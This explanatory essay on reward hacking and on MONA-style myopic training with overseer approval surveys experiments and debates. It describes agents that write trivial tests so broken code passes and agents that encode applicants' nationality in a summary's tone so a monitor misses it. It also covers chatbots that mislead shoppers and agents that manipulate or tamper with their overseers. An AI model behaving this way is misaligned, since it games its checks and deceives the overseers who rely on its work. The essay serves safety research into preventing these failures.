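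The best plan for an ordinary RL agent is to set the reward for each rock and each diamond to +1 and push everything into the goal area. With one rock and one diamond there, the agent observes a reward of 2 per step, although the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007. The agent simulates possible futures and evaluates them with the reward function it has now. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward settings at that time. At step $k$, the agent maximizes

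$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

Changing a setting now gains the agent nothing directly, because the changed setting doesn't appear in the sum on the left.

An overseer who forecasts outcomes can similarly either predict how they will rate the finished work or judge the result they expect by their present standards. Suppose the coding agent writes easy tests and plans to follow them with a report so persuasive that the overseer will rate the finished work at 1.0. An overseer who accurately predicts that rating gives the easy tests 1.0, while one who foresees the same events but applies their present standards gives them 0.2. Scoring an action early therefore protects the judgement only if the overseer does not defer to their later, possibly manipulated opinion.

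Present standards can be wrong, though, and relying on them can block a correction. Everitt and colleagues show this with two versions of the diamond-collecting agent. The first takes into account that changed settings would change its later behaviour, but it still judges the future by its present, faulty settings, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. The second plans as if it will always follow its present settings. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user or tamper with the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. By analogy, an overseer with a mistaken standard might approve of an action that prevents anyone from correcting that standard later.

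Evaluating the future with the current reward function also stops an agent from changing the function, but not from exploiting flaws it already has. In the coding task, the current scoring program already gives the easy tests 1.0. Everitt and colleagues say their methods do not settle how to specify a good reward function. Under MONA, the overseer must also see why a plan would succeed, whereas an agent that runs its own simulations can search for futures that the current function scores incorrectly.

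An agent can corrupt the evidence as well as the standard. In another version of the gridworld, the agent adds fake diamonds to what it observes, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping little pictures to a camera lens. They discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than on its latest observation. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. An overseer of the coding agent can take the corresponding precaution by forecasting whether the code will work rather than whether the tests will pass.

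Ordinary RL can get some of this protection too, by judging a change by present values before it happens. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adds a check to algorithms that learn a value function from stored experience. Before the agent learns from a new experience, the check forecasts how training would go with and without it. It scores both forecasts with a frozen estimate of the agent's return, and rejects the experience if including it would lower the score. The paper reports less reward hacking in gridworlds and modified simulated-robot tasks, with true reward close to that of an "Oracle" baseline. But the check depends on the quality of the frozen estimate, and would presumably accept a hack that the estimate already scored highly.

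### Corruption before the outcome

An action can corrupt the overseer's judgement of it, even when the judgement is made too early for the outcome to do so. *RLHS* (2025) studies this problem in language models that learn from human ratings. A person who rates an answer as soon as they read it relies on a prediction of its consequences, and the answer may have distorted that prediction. In the coding task, suppose the agent adds a confident explanation of why ten isosceles triangles are enough, and this raises the overseer's forecast for the easy tests from 0.5 to 0.75. That is higher than the 0.7 forecast for the thorough tests, so the agent learns both the hack and the explanation.

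As a remedy, *RLHS* proposes simulated hindsight, in which a model simulates what would follow and the rater sees the result before giving a score. If the simulation showed the code failing on ordinary triangles, the overseer could lower the score to 0.2. The paper argues that this separates the feedback from predictions the AI may have compromised, and shows theoretically that hindsight generally reduces misalignment.

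Farquhar and colleagues agree that the problem exists but classify it as single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not address. They prefer to keep foresight-based feedback for future superhuman systems and to deal with single-step hacks in other ways, because showing overseers the consequences of an action can bring back multi-step hacks. Which approach is safer depends partly on whether an agent can more easily mislead an overseer with a single action or with a series of events the overseer observes.

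Myopic training still helps when persuasion takes many steps. Heath notes that an agent can game approval by planning over many steps to influence it. Myopic training does not reinforce the early steps for the higher scores that follow, just as it does not reinforce tampering for rewards that come only later.

### A prediction market as overseer

Overseers who cannot foresee enough can ask better forecasters. One option Farquhar and colleagues consider is a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay out according to a future result, and the price serves as a forecast. But if traders forecast recorded reward, the overseer may endorse a hack that nobody has pointed out to them.

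Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with their loan task, in which the agent summarizes an application without the applicant's nationality and then makes a decision from the summary. Knowing the nationality would help the agent predict repayment. If the agent hides it in the summary's wording, a trader who notices will expect the agent to earn a high reward and buy the contract. The trader has no reason to mention that the designers would object. The purchase raises the price, the overseer passes the price on as approval, and training reinforces hiding the nationality.

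The price exists before the agent makes its loan decision, so Theorem 3.1 still applies, but the hack succeeds because the forecast includes it. Farquhar and colleagues describe the difficulty as a principal-agent problem, in which the overseer delegates the forecast to people whose interests differ from the overseer's.

The overseer can change those interests by changing what the contracts pay for. In the coding task, contracts that pay the recorded reward would price the easy tests at 1.0, whereas contracts that pay the intended value would price them at 0.2. But someone has to determine the intended value when the contracts come due. If reviewers miss the problem nine times in ten and then rate the work at 1.0, the expected payment is

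$$0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$$

which is more than for either alternative. Skilled traders would forecast the reviewers' mistakes along with everything else. To bring the easy tests below the thorough ones, at 0.8, the reviewers would have to catch the problem more than a quarter of the time.

A reader of the MONA blog post objected that traders might correctly guess that a series of steps will lead to whatever the contract defines as a good outcome, even if no individual understands why. A MONA co-author agreed that with a prediction market, "it's no longer accurate to say that individual humans understand the strategy". In the coding task, such a market could correctly rate the unfamiliar method at 0.9. But an overseer who sees only prices cannot tell whether a high price comes from a good method or from a flaw in how the contracts pay out.

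### What limited foresight gives up

The unfamiliar method in the table resembles a famous move in Go. AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind trained partly by RL, played it as move 37 in the second game of its match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players, who at first took it for a blunder, but after the game people understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous the move was, and that learning such a move with MONA would be "difficult, if not impossible".

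Outcome-based RL could safely learn Move 37 because the rules of Go define winning exactly, so recorded reward and intended value are the same. Go has no equivalent of the easy tests, and an overseer with limited foresight would make the agent weaker without preventing any hacks. When the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands could be a discovery like Move 37, or it could score well only because of an error in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always tell which it is, or even notice that they need to ask.

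The numbers in the table show how the choice depends on the odds. Suppose outcome-based RL finds a plan that nobody understands, and the plan is a hack worth 0.2 with probability $p$ and a discovery worth 0.9 otherwise. Its expected value is

$$0.2p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 - 0.7p$$

The thorough tests are worth 0.8, so they are the better choice if $p$ is above 1/7, or about 14%. If the hack did serious damage and was worth −10, the thorough tests would be better even at a $p$ of 1%. If the discovery was worth 9 and the hack still 0.2, the unexplained plan would be better unless $p$ was above about 93%.

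The relevant probability is the chance that the plan that training selects is a hack, which can be much higher than the share of hacks among all plans. Suppose the agent can find ten plans that nobody understands. Nine are real discoveries with a recorded reward of 0.9, and one is a hack with a recorded reward of 1.0. A tenth of the plans are hacks, but outcome-based RL picks the hack every time.

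Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. *Scalable oversight*, a family of methods for helping people judge work they could not judge unaided, is meant to widen that area, and MONA is meant to keep the agent inside it. An agent can still learn methods that no human would have invented, provided it can explain them well enough. If the agent's explanation of the unfamiliar method raised the overseer's score from 0.4 to 0.85, the agent would learn that method instead of writing thorough tests.

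In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the AI systems of the time with MONA, because they considered the harm those systems could do too limited to justify the sacrifice. They proposed it for systems with strongly superhuman abilities, and expected to lose some good strategies along with the harmful ones.

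## How the approval is produced, and what experiments show

An overseer can score an action by thinking about it, asking forecasters, simulating what follows, or waiting for the real result. Farquhar and colleagues list six such methods in roughly decreasing order of safety, and the last turns MONA back into outcome-based RL. Published experiments cover only part of this range. In one, a reward hack that myopic training had prevented came back when the researchers changed only the source of the approval.

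### Six sources of approval

Suppose an overseer in the loan task must score the agent's summary, which omits the applicant's nationality, before the agent uses it to accept or reject the applicant. The six methods differ in who completes the task after that point and whether anyone actually does.

| Source of approval | Who makes the loan decision | Outcome information that enters |
|---|---|---|
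| Overseer forecasts their own continuation | The overseer, in imagination | None beyond the overseer's forecast |
| Overseer forecasts how useful the action will be | The agent, in the overseer's imagination | None beyond the overseer's forecast |
| A stronger predictor makes either forecast | As above | The predictor's forecast, perhaps without its reasons |
| Overseer finishes the episode, usually in a simulator | The overseer | The reward for the overseer's decision |
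| Agent finishes the episode in a simulator | The agent | The simulated reward for the agent's decision |
| Agent finishes the real episode | The agent | The recorded reward itself |

An overseer who forecasts how they would continue from the action themselves asks whether the summary would help them decide well. Farquhar and colleagues consider this one of the safest options but probably too conservative, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not carry out themselves. The overseer can allow for such plans by forecasting how useful the action will be to the agent instead. They can also delegate either forecast to a research team or a prediction market, but the forecasters might foresee a hack and not mention it.

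With the other three methods, either the overseer or the agent plays the episode to the end. If the overseer makes the loan decision and uses the resulting reward as approval, the agent gets no credit for hacks that the overseer would almost never complete. But it does get credit for a summary that nudges the overseer towards a rewarded decision, even if the overseer doesn't notice. If the agent finishes the episode in a perfect simulator, its incentives are similar to those of ordinary RL. With an imperfect simulator, the agent at least gets no credit for exploiting features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues say that a developer could just as well run ordinary RL inside the simulator.

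Finally, the overseer can wait for the real episode to end and calculate approval from its rewards. For the booking agent, the return from the second click onwards is 0.9, so the approval for "Book" is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. In general, the total score for an action is

$$r_i + \gamma\, G_{i+1} = G_i$$

which is the return that outcome-based RL would have used for the same action. The training is then outcome-based RL in all but name.

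Some of these methods estimate the same quantity. Let $\mu$ be the overseer's policy and $\pi$ the agent's. Imagining the overseer's decision and having the overseer make it both estimate $Q^\mu$, while forecasting the agent's success and letting the agent finish both estimate $Q^\pi$. If forecasts of recorded reward were perfect, the two methods in each pair would give the same scores on average, and neither would rank as safer than the other.

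Outcome information can also influence approval without any simulation. Filan (2025) gave an example when he interviewed David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, on the podcast AXRP. Suppose an AI system sets up another optimizer, such as a computer program or a company, and the overseer checks only that the optimizer's target is sensible. The overseer may not know how the optimizer will reach the target, but can correctly expect that it will and approve the setup on that basis. Lindner agreed that this overseer is in effect giving the outcome reward early, as part of the approval.

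### Step scores computed from rollouts

Developers of language models can score a step in a solution automatically by having a model finish the solution from that step several times and counting how often it reaches the known answer. Each completed attempt is called a *rollout*. For example, if a model has written three lines of a solution to a mathematics problem and six of eight rollouts from that point reach the known answer, the third line scores 6/8 = 0.75.

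MONA does not allow an action's score to depend on observing the action's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out methods such as *Math-Shepherd* (2024), which rewards mathematical reasoning step by step without human annotation.

Where a rollout score falls on the scale depends on which model writes the remaining lines. If the model in training writes them, the average over many rollouts approaches $Q^\pi$, the credit that outcome-based RL gives on average. If a separate, fixed model writes them, the method resembles having the overseer finish the episode, with the fixed model in the overseer's place. A developer can also reward the change in the success rate from one line to the next, which is the idea behind *process advantage verifiers*. For a myopic learner, this subtracts the same number from every candidate for the next line, so their ranking stays the same and still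 depends on outcome information.

This matters less where outcomes are easy to check. A mathematics problem with a known answer leaves less room for hacking than a loan decision with a biased label. However, a faulty step still scores well if it happens to lead to the right answer.

### Writing tests under two horizons

In their main comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same feedback. For the test-writing task, they trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems, with ten random seeds per method. Gemini models already did well on such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by prompting the model to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions. They judged the code by separate high-quality tests that were not used in the reward.

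Outcome-based RL earned more recorded reward than MONA but did worse on the separate tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes, but the outcome-based agent already wrote narrower tests. One problem asked for a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word. The outcome-based agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences.

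By about 500 steps, the outcome-based agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Both `return A` and `return sorted(A)` pass all ten copies of this test, but the reward included a penalty of 0.002 per character of code, so `return A`, which is eight characters shorter, scored 0.016 higher. Later in training, the agent settled on functions that return a constant.

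### Whether the rater explains the result

Filan asked why the myopic agent avoided trivial tests at all, since the rater was supposed to score them as highly as varied ones. Trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write. If only correctness counted, an agent might even score better with trivial tests, because it would make fewer mistakes on them.

Lindner expected that, with a score for correctness alone, the model would not write trivial tests by default and training would not push it to start. But he thought the main reason was probably the rater, a language model that seemed to favour more comprehensive tests even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the final score as the "overall quality and effectiveness" of the tests. Lindner acknowledged that the team had not run the experiment with correctness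 alone.

He also pointed out that both methods used the same rater. To see why this matters, suppose the rater takes 0.05 off the test score when tests are repetitive. The test score has one-tenth weight, so this lowers the agent's reward by 0.005. If the easy tests then raise the code score from 0.7 to 1.0, an outcome-based agent gains 0.3, which outweighs the penalty, so it learns the hack. The later gain doesn't reinforce the myopic agent's choice of tests, so even this small penalty steers it towards varied ones.

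The experiment is therefore good evidence that passing the code score back to the test-writing step caused the hack. It is weaker evidence about how a myopic agent behaves when the overseer is indifferent between the honest step and the first step of a hack. As Filan argued, the agent's behavior in that case depends a lot on what the model is inclined to try first. Lindner replied that a human overseer would usually find the first step of a hack at least slightly odd and rate it lower. That is plausible for ten identical tests, but less so for a step that looks like ordinary good work.

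### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

The loan experiment tests whether an agent learns to pass on forbidden information. Farquhar and colleagues generated synthetic applications, labelled each one "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. As a result, comparing income with expenses predicts 70% of the labels correctly, while nationality predicts all of them.

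A decision that matches the label earns +1, and any other decision earns −1. An agent that goes only by cash flow can expect

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

while one that knows the nationality can earn 1. A second model monitors the summary and deducts up to 1 point for any reference to nationality, even an indirect one.

The researchers again used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with five seeds per method. The MONA agents earned a reward of about 0.4, roughly the most possible without using nationality, and the outcome-based agents earned more. The monitor's penalties were below 0.002 for both, so a developer who checked only the monitor would have seen no problem.

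To test whether nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed it in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The score of an agent that relied entirely on nationality would drop from 1 to −1, while that of an agent that used only cash flow would stay at 0.4. The outcome-based agents' scores fell sharply, and the MONA agents' scores hardly changed.

The outcome-based agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. In their summaries, the agents credited her with "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh, but warned that her income and expenses left "very little disposable income" when she was English and otherwise identical.

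In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The outcome-based agent still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before RL, and that this shaped what it explored. This supports Filan's point that a model's initial habits can matter a lot. It also means the monitor probably contributed little to the original result.

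### Approval from a frozen decision-maker

The most direct evidence on the equivalence question comes from a variation on this task. Farquhar and colleagues kept the training myopic but replaced the rater's approval with the result of a rollout. A model kept frozen during training read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The reward for the agent's own later decision did not count toward the summary.

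The loan hack came back. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone without being told to. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationality, they found that it was again influencing decisions.

Suppose the frozen model matches the label 70% of the time when it reads neutral summaries, for an average reward of 0.4. If a gloomier tone for English applicants raises this to 80%, the average reward becomes $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Myopic training on this approval favours the gloomy tone by 0.2, but the monitor would score both versions the same.

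Theorem 3.1 does not exclude this, because the causal diagram now has an extra path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval. The approval is a sample of $Q^\mu$, where $\mu$ is the frozen model's policy. Earlier, one step of improvement over an honest overseer's policy was too little to find a two-step hack, but one step was enough here because the frozen model already reacted to tone. Freezing the model prevented the agent from coordinating with its own future self, but the agent could still exploit the frozen model's existing tendencies.

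Farquhar and colleagues also separated these two effects in ordinary RL by giving the agents' summaries to a frozen model and comparing its reward with what the agents earned by making the decisions themselves. The MONA agents' advantage over the frozen model was about 50% of their own reward, because they wrote neutral summaries and learned to decide well from them. The outcome-based agents had little advantage at first, so early in training they were mostly exploiting the original model's decision habits. Their advantage later rose to a similar level as they learned a code that they could interpret in their second step better than the frozen model could. The researchers describe the early strategy as closer to a single-step hack and the later one as a true multi-step hack.

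The frozen-model result shows that myopic training does not prevent a hack when outcomes enter through the approval. It comes from one task with deliberately biased labels, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. But a fixed stand-in for the overseer was enough to bring the hack back, without anyone replaying the agent's real episode.

### When simulated outcomes help

Outcome information can also correct an overseer whom the agent has misled. *RLHS* tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper might need an 8K television but have to rely on the chatbot for the specifications. Some chatbots trained on immediate feedback and others on simulated hindsight, where the rating came only after a simulated shopper had decided what to buy and learned whether it met the requirement. A language model supplied the ratings and the simulated outcomes during training.

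The experiment measured the benefit to the shopper separately from their satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable item scored −1, and buying a suitable item scored the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit fell below 0. In one example, none of the three televisions on offer had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight told the shopper that none met the requirement.

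*RLHS* then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who each handled one of ten shopping scenarios:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned the outcome, so their first ratings did not show that one chatbot was misleading them.

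This is compatible with the loan result, although both experiments scored the agent's text by what a model did after reading it. In the loan task, the outcome labels rewarded discrimination, so using the outcome as approval rewarded it too. In the shopping task, the rater's first impression was wrong and the check on the purchase was correct. Outcome information helped where the outcome was a better guide to intended value than the overseer's forecast.

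The shopping experiment also scored each conversation as a whole, so it doesn't test Farquhar and colleagues' concern that hindsight could bring back multi-step hacks.

### Horizon and noise in a gridworld

Both language-model tasks in the MONA experiments have only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a 4×4 grid where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole.

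The recorded reward is 1 for each box, minus 0.01 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The intended reward is +1 for the first box but −1 for the second. An agent that plans to the end of the episode gains from blocking the camera whenever it has time, because the extra box adds 1 to the recorded reward and the extra steps subtract at most 0.5.

The researchers calculated approval from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. They then added random noise to simulate a worse overseer, and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. Without noise, the fully myopic agent did the task as intended, and longer horizons made the hack more common. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without hacking.

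A developer would not usually know where that safe range ends. In a variation with see-through boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned the hack. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers will have to estimate the limit conservatively, since they won't know how complicated the hacks in a real task are.

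Agents trained without any approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval. Very noisy approval can therefore be less safe than none, presumably because random errors sometimes favour the steps that lead to a hack.

In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always hacked and trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, using noiseless approval and a one-step horizon. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many training steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. This makes it unlikely that MONA works in this environment only because the agent never discovers the hack. The published curve shows the best of three runs, though the other two were similar.

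The noiseless approval in these experiments contains exact information about what would happen next in the grid. It doesn't teach the hack, because it is calculated from a continuation in which no second box is pushed in. So the safety of an approval scheme depends on whose later behaviour produces the outcome and which reward measures it, as well as on how much outcome information the approval contains.

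In an auction task that the researchers left out of their main results, agents ended up bidding up to their limits under both outcome-based RL and MONA. Two agents bid against each other repeatedly, and each was sure to value the item more in half of the auctions. Outcome-based RL was supposed to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried ways of coordinating, such as opening at 0.0001 or 0.01 to signal how much they were willing to pay, and earned more when they did, but they never settled on one. Farquhar and colleagues blame the training setup, which involved two learning agents and much longer episodes. Because outcome-based RL did not produce the hack, the task could not show whether MONA prevents it.

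### Approval learned from data

Heath first confirmed the original contrast using the MONA team's released results, without training new agents, and then tested learned overseers in the same gridworld. In the released results, outcome-based RL hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. MONA hacked in none and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

His learned overseer consists of two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that an action leads to the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it leads to the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. The classifiers are trained on the outcomes of sampled episodes, so the approval reflects past outcomes, but the overseer scores each action before its result is known.

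No learned overseer brought back strong reward hacking. The best one produced no hacking, but its agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and failed in the rest. The agent's average true return was −0.363, compared with −0.5 for an agent that wanders for all 50 steps.

Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most used a single seed. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or one that hacked. He also asks whether the learned approval constrained the agent or was too weak to train any coherent behaviour, but the question can't be answered from these runs.

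Another limitation is that one of the two classifiers predicts the hack specifically, so the designers must already know what the hack is and have labelled examples of it. MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer cannot detect. A closer test would train the overseer only on examples labelled as success or failure by the recorded reward, so that successful hacks count as successes. Heath proposes testing approval based on rollouts under the overseer's policy and under the agent's own, which would extend the frozen-model result to longer tasks.

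### A procedure for testing a scheme

These experiments suggest a way to check whether an approval scheme behaves like outcome-based RL. The check requires a small version of the task with a known reward hack and a measure of intended value that training never uses.

1. Fix the rewards and vary the horizon. Train one agent myopically and another on full returns, with the same step scores, the same starting model and several seeds. If only the second agent hacks, the backward flow of credit is responsible. If neither hacks, as in the auction task, the test has shown nothing about the scheme.

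2. Keep the training myopic and vary the outcome information. Start with an overseer who sees only the action and its context, then add rollouts by a fixed model, and then rollouts by the agent itself. The point at which the hack appears shows how much outcome information the scheme can tolerate on this task.

3. Check what the overseer prefers before training starts. Have the overseer score matched pairs of actions, one honest and one that sets up the hack. If the scores are equal, a good result may depend on the model's initial habits. For the test-writing task, this would also mean running the missing experiment with a rater that scores only correctness.

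4. Score the trained agents on intended value, using separate tests or changes to the input such as swapping the applicant's nationality. Report how often each agent succeeds as well as how often it hacks, so that a low hacking rate caused by general failure is visible. Zero hacks in 100 independent episodes is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

5. Start one run from an agent that already hacks. If myopic training removes the hack, the scheme is discouraging it. If the hack persists, the scheme may have looked safe earlier only because the agent had not found it.

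## Whether approval can be accurate enough to be useful and still differ from outcomes

The language-model experiments used tasks with only two steps, so the overseer never had to look far ahead. On a long project, an overseer who foresees too little will train a useless agent, and one who foresees more may approve the same hacks that outcome-based RL would reinforce. Ngo argued in 2020 that a safe level of foresight between the two is unlikely to exist. If he was right, the equivalence matters in practice even though no overseer's approval is perfectly accurate.

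### Ngo's argument

Ngo was concerned with *competitive* agents, meaning agents about as capable as those that developers could train by other methods. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To train a competitive agent on approval, an overseer must give higher scores to actions that lead to better long-term results.
2. The overseer can do this only by predicting what each action will lead to and judging the predicted results.
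3. Someone who judges predicted results can make the same mistakes, and fall for the same manipulation, as someone who judges actual results.
4. Approval good enough to train a competitive agent therefore rewards the same bad plans as outcome-based RL.

He described such an overseer as mentally calculating a reward function and converting it to a value function. The overseer could skip this calculation by waiting to see what happens.

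His main example is an agent that writes bestselling novels one paragraph at a time, on the assumption that a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone. The agent plans a series of paragraphs that make a good novel and also contain propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer sees only the first paragraph and judges how good an opening it is by predicting the rest of the book, including the propaganda. The predicted propaganda influences them slightly, so they score the opening slightly higher, and training reinforces the planning behind it.

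The overseer might try to predict that propaganda is coming without imagining what it says. Ngo replied that the propaganda might be part of what makes the book sell, so the overseer has to analyse its effect on readers before scoring the opening. He also argued that the overseer can't just mark down anything that would manipulate them, because if they could recognise such passages in advance, myopic training would have no advantage.

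Ngo accepted that perhaps nobody can imagine hundreds of future paragraphs vividly enough to be persuaded by them, but he thought an overseer with such vague forecasts couldn't supervise detailed work either. Suppose the agent is building a rocket in simulation and makes particular nuts and bolts months before it needs them. The overseer can reward it for making the right ones only if they can predict which ones the rocket will need. Ngo thought engineering generally tolerates less imprecision than persuasion does, so an overseer whose forecasts were too vague to recreate the propaganda would also be unable to identify the right bolts. He didn't rule out an overseer who could supervise the rocket without recreating the propaganda, but he considered it pretty unlikely.

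### Whether people approve by forecasting

Shah granted that if people could specify the right reward, having the overseer predict consequences instead would be a serious handicap. He defended approval because people usually can't specify the right reward, and because small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval rarely do. Most simple rewards give an agent a reason to gain resources and influence, since these help with almost any goal. Under approval, the agent has a reason to gain influence only if the overseer approves of it.

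Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of actions to the extent that they lead to more berries, and gaining power leads to more berries, the overseer will approve of gaining power. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. They then debated whether people could express that disapproval equally well through rewards. Shah thought people are better at giving approval than rewards, and mentioned an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to go round in circles. A person approving its actions one by one would not have approved of the circling. He largely accepted that a person giving rewards by hand would have prevented it too.

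The answer depends partly on what counts as a small error. Keeping errors small in long-term value is harder than keeping them equally small in reward per step, so Shah's claim is partly true by definition. Ngo objected to measuring an error by how many states it affects. A small fault in how an overseer forms judgements can distort their scores in many states.

The robot experiments by Knox and Stone partly support Shah. People's feedback trained myopic agents well and long-sighted agents badly, but the trainers already knew the way to the water. Ngo agreed that approval comes more naturally when people know what they want the agent to do and only have to push it in that direction. He expected the advantage to disappear when the agent has to find strategies that nobody knows.

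Shah also rejected the premise that people can approve of useful actions only by forecasting results. In his experience, people mostly follow habits and heuristics, and work out consequences only when something is new to them. Most people reject killing one person to use their organs to save five others, and he doubted that they reach this judgment by comparing outcomes. Ngo thought people do judge by outcomes by default. He said it would be a compelling counterargument if someone could identify and reward good reasoning steps without working out where they lead, but he expected this to be very hard. Both agreed that this was their main disagreement.

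Rules and habits seem better suited to rejecting actions than to choosing them. Anyone who knows logic can check that a line in a proof follows from the previous ones without predicting whether the proof will succeed, but many valid lines don't help complete the proof. An overseer can use forecasts to find promising actions and rules to veto some of them. The forecasts make the agent useful, even though the vetoes make the overseer's approval differ from the recorded outcomes.

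### An overseer stronger than the agent

Both examples become less worrying if the overseer is much more capable than the agent. Shah had in mind two ways to achieve this. In *iterated amplification*, a person works with copies of the current model to supervise the next one, and this repeats as the models improve. In *debate*, two models argue in front of a judge, so the judge and one model together supervise the other. The combined overseer is too slow to use as the product, so developers would train a faster agent on its approval. That agent could be more capable than any unaided human but weaker than its overseer, and could still come up with strategies the overseer would have found given time.

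Shah conceded that his case depends on this. If the agent is more capable than its overseer, he would not expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary RL at producing the right behaviour. Ngo said he had also been assuming a stronger overseer, and that to settle the question we would need to better understand what happens during amplification. He expected debates about which action to take to benefit greatly from letting the judge see later outcomes.

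Shah initially suggested recovering some of that benefit by letting the overseer watch a whole episode before scoring each action in it. Ngo pointed out that if the agent spends several actions manipulating the overseer into loving the final state, the overseer will score all of those actions highly, doing the same credit assignment that an RL algorithm would have done. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a given number of actions should not wait that many actions before scoring. Ngo edited his post to call this arrangement "semi-myopia". It makes supervision easier but is more open to manipulation, and MONA excludes it.

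### Many approvals and one dangerous plan

Alex Turner, who has studied why agents seek power, raised a different doubt. He compared an agent that maximizes a reward for Turner having a fun day with one that takes whichever action Turner thinks will lead to a fun adventure. He expected the first agent to take over the world but saw no reason to expect that of the second. For a dangerous plan to receive the most approval, many roughly independent judgements would all have to favour it.

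Ngo argued that the judgements are not independent, because the overseer evaluates every action by asking whether it will lead to the same result. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves the whole plan is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If all five depend on one mistaken belief about where the plan leads, the chance is one in ten.

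Abram Demski made a similar distinction in the same discussion. He thought independent noise in a trusted overseer's answers would do little harm, but that one wrong conclusion about human values would be dangerous if it spread to many other answers. Real overseers' errors are presumably somewhere in between, because overseers carry their beliefs from one step to the next but also have another chance at each step to notice something odd.

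Turner also objected to inferring danger from the fact that every approval function corresponds to some reward function. If an overseer scored every action at random, Ngo's formula would turn those scores into a reward function. Most reward functions favour seeking power, but an agent following random scores would hardly seek it. Turner concluded that any argument about approval has to use specific facts about how the overseer decides what to approve.

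When Turner asked why manipulating an overseer would lead to seeking power in particular, Ngo gave the same answer as for the berries. An overseer who wants a competitive agent has to approve of actions that help reach valuable states, and gaining power helps. If the overseer objects to some ways of gaining power, a reward function can penalize them too, as long as its designers can notice them equally well. Turner called this the likely crux but had no time to reply. He later said he had been thinking about agents that reason myopically, whereas Ngo had been writing about how developers train agents.

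### Copying the overseer

Hubinger proposed an exception called *imitative amplification*, in which the overseer produces their own answer and training rewards the agent for matching it. The overseer never judges the agent's action. In the novel example, an overseer who writes their own opening paragraph has no reason to imagine the agent's propaganda, and the agent gains nothing by planning any. The overseer may think hard about the consequences of their own paragraph, but they don't evaluate the consequences of the agent's.

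Ngo called this a reasonable point and added it to his post as a note, but he did not change his conclusion because he did not expect imitative amplification to be competitive with other methods. Hubinger in turn found it plausible that developers could produce an agent that reasons myopically without using myopic training.

The exception doesn't cover MONA, whose overseer reads the agent's action and scores it. This lets a MONA agent improve on its overseer by proposing something the overseer would not have thought of but recognises as good. It also lets the agent influence the score. Having the overseer only write answers for the agent to copy would remove that risk, but it would also prevent the improvement.

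### The novel, five years later

In 2025, Filan raised the novel example with Lindner on AXRP. He added a version in which the overseer doesn't notice the propaganda but approves of the opening because they correctly predict that the book will sell.

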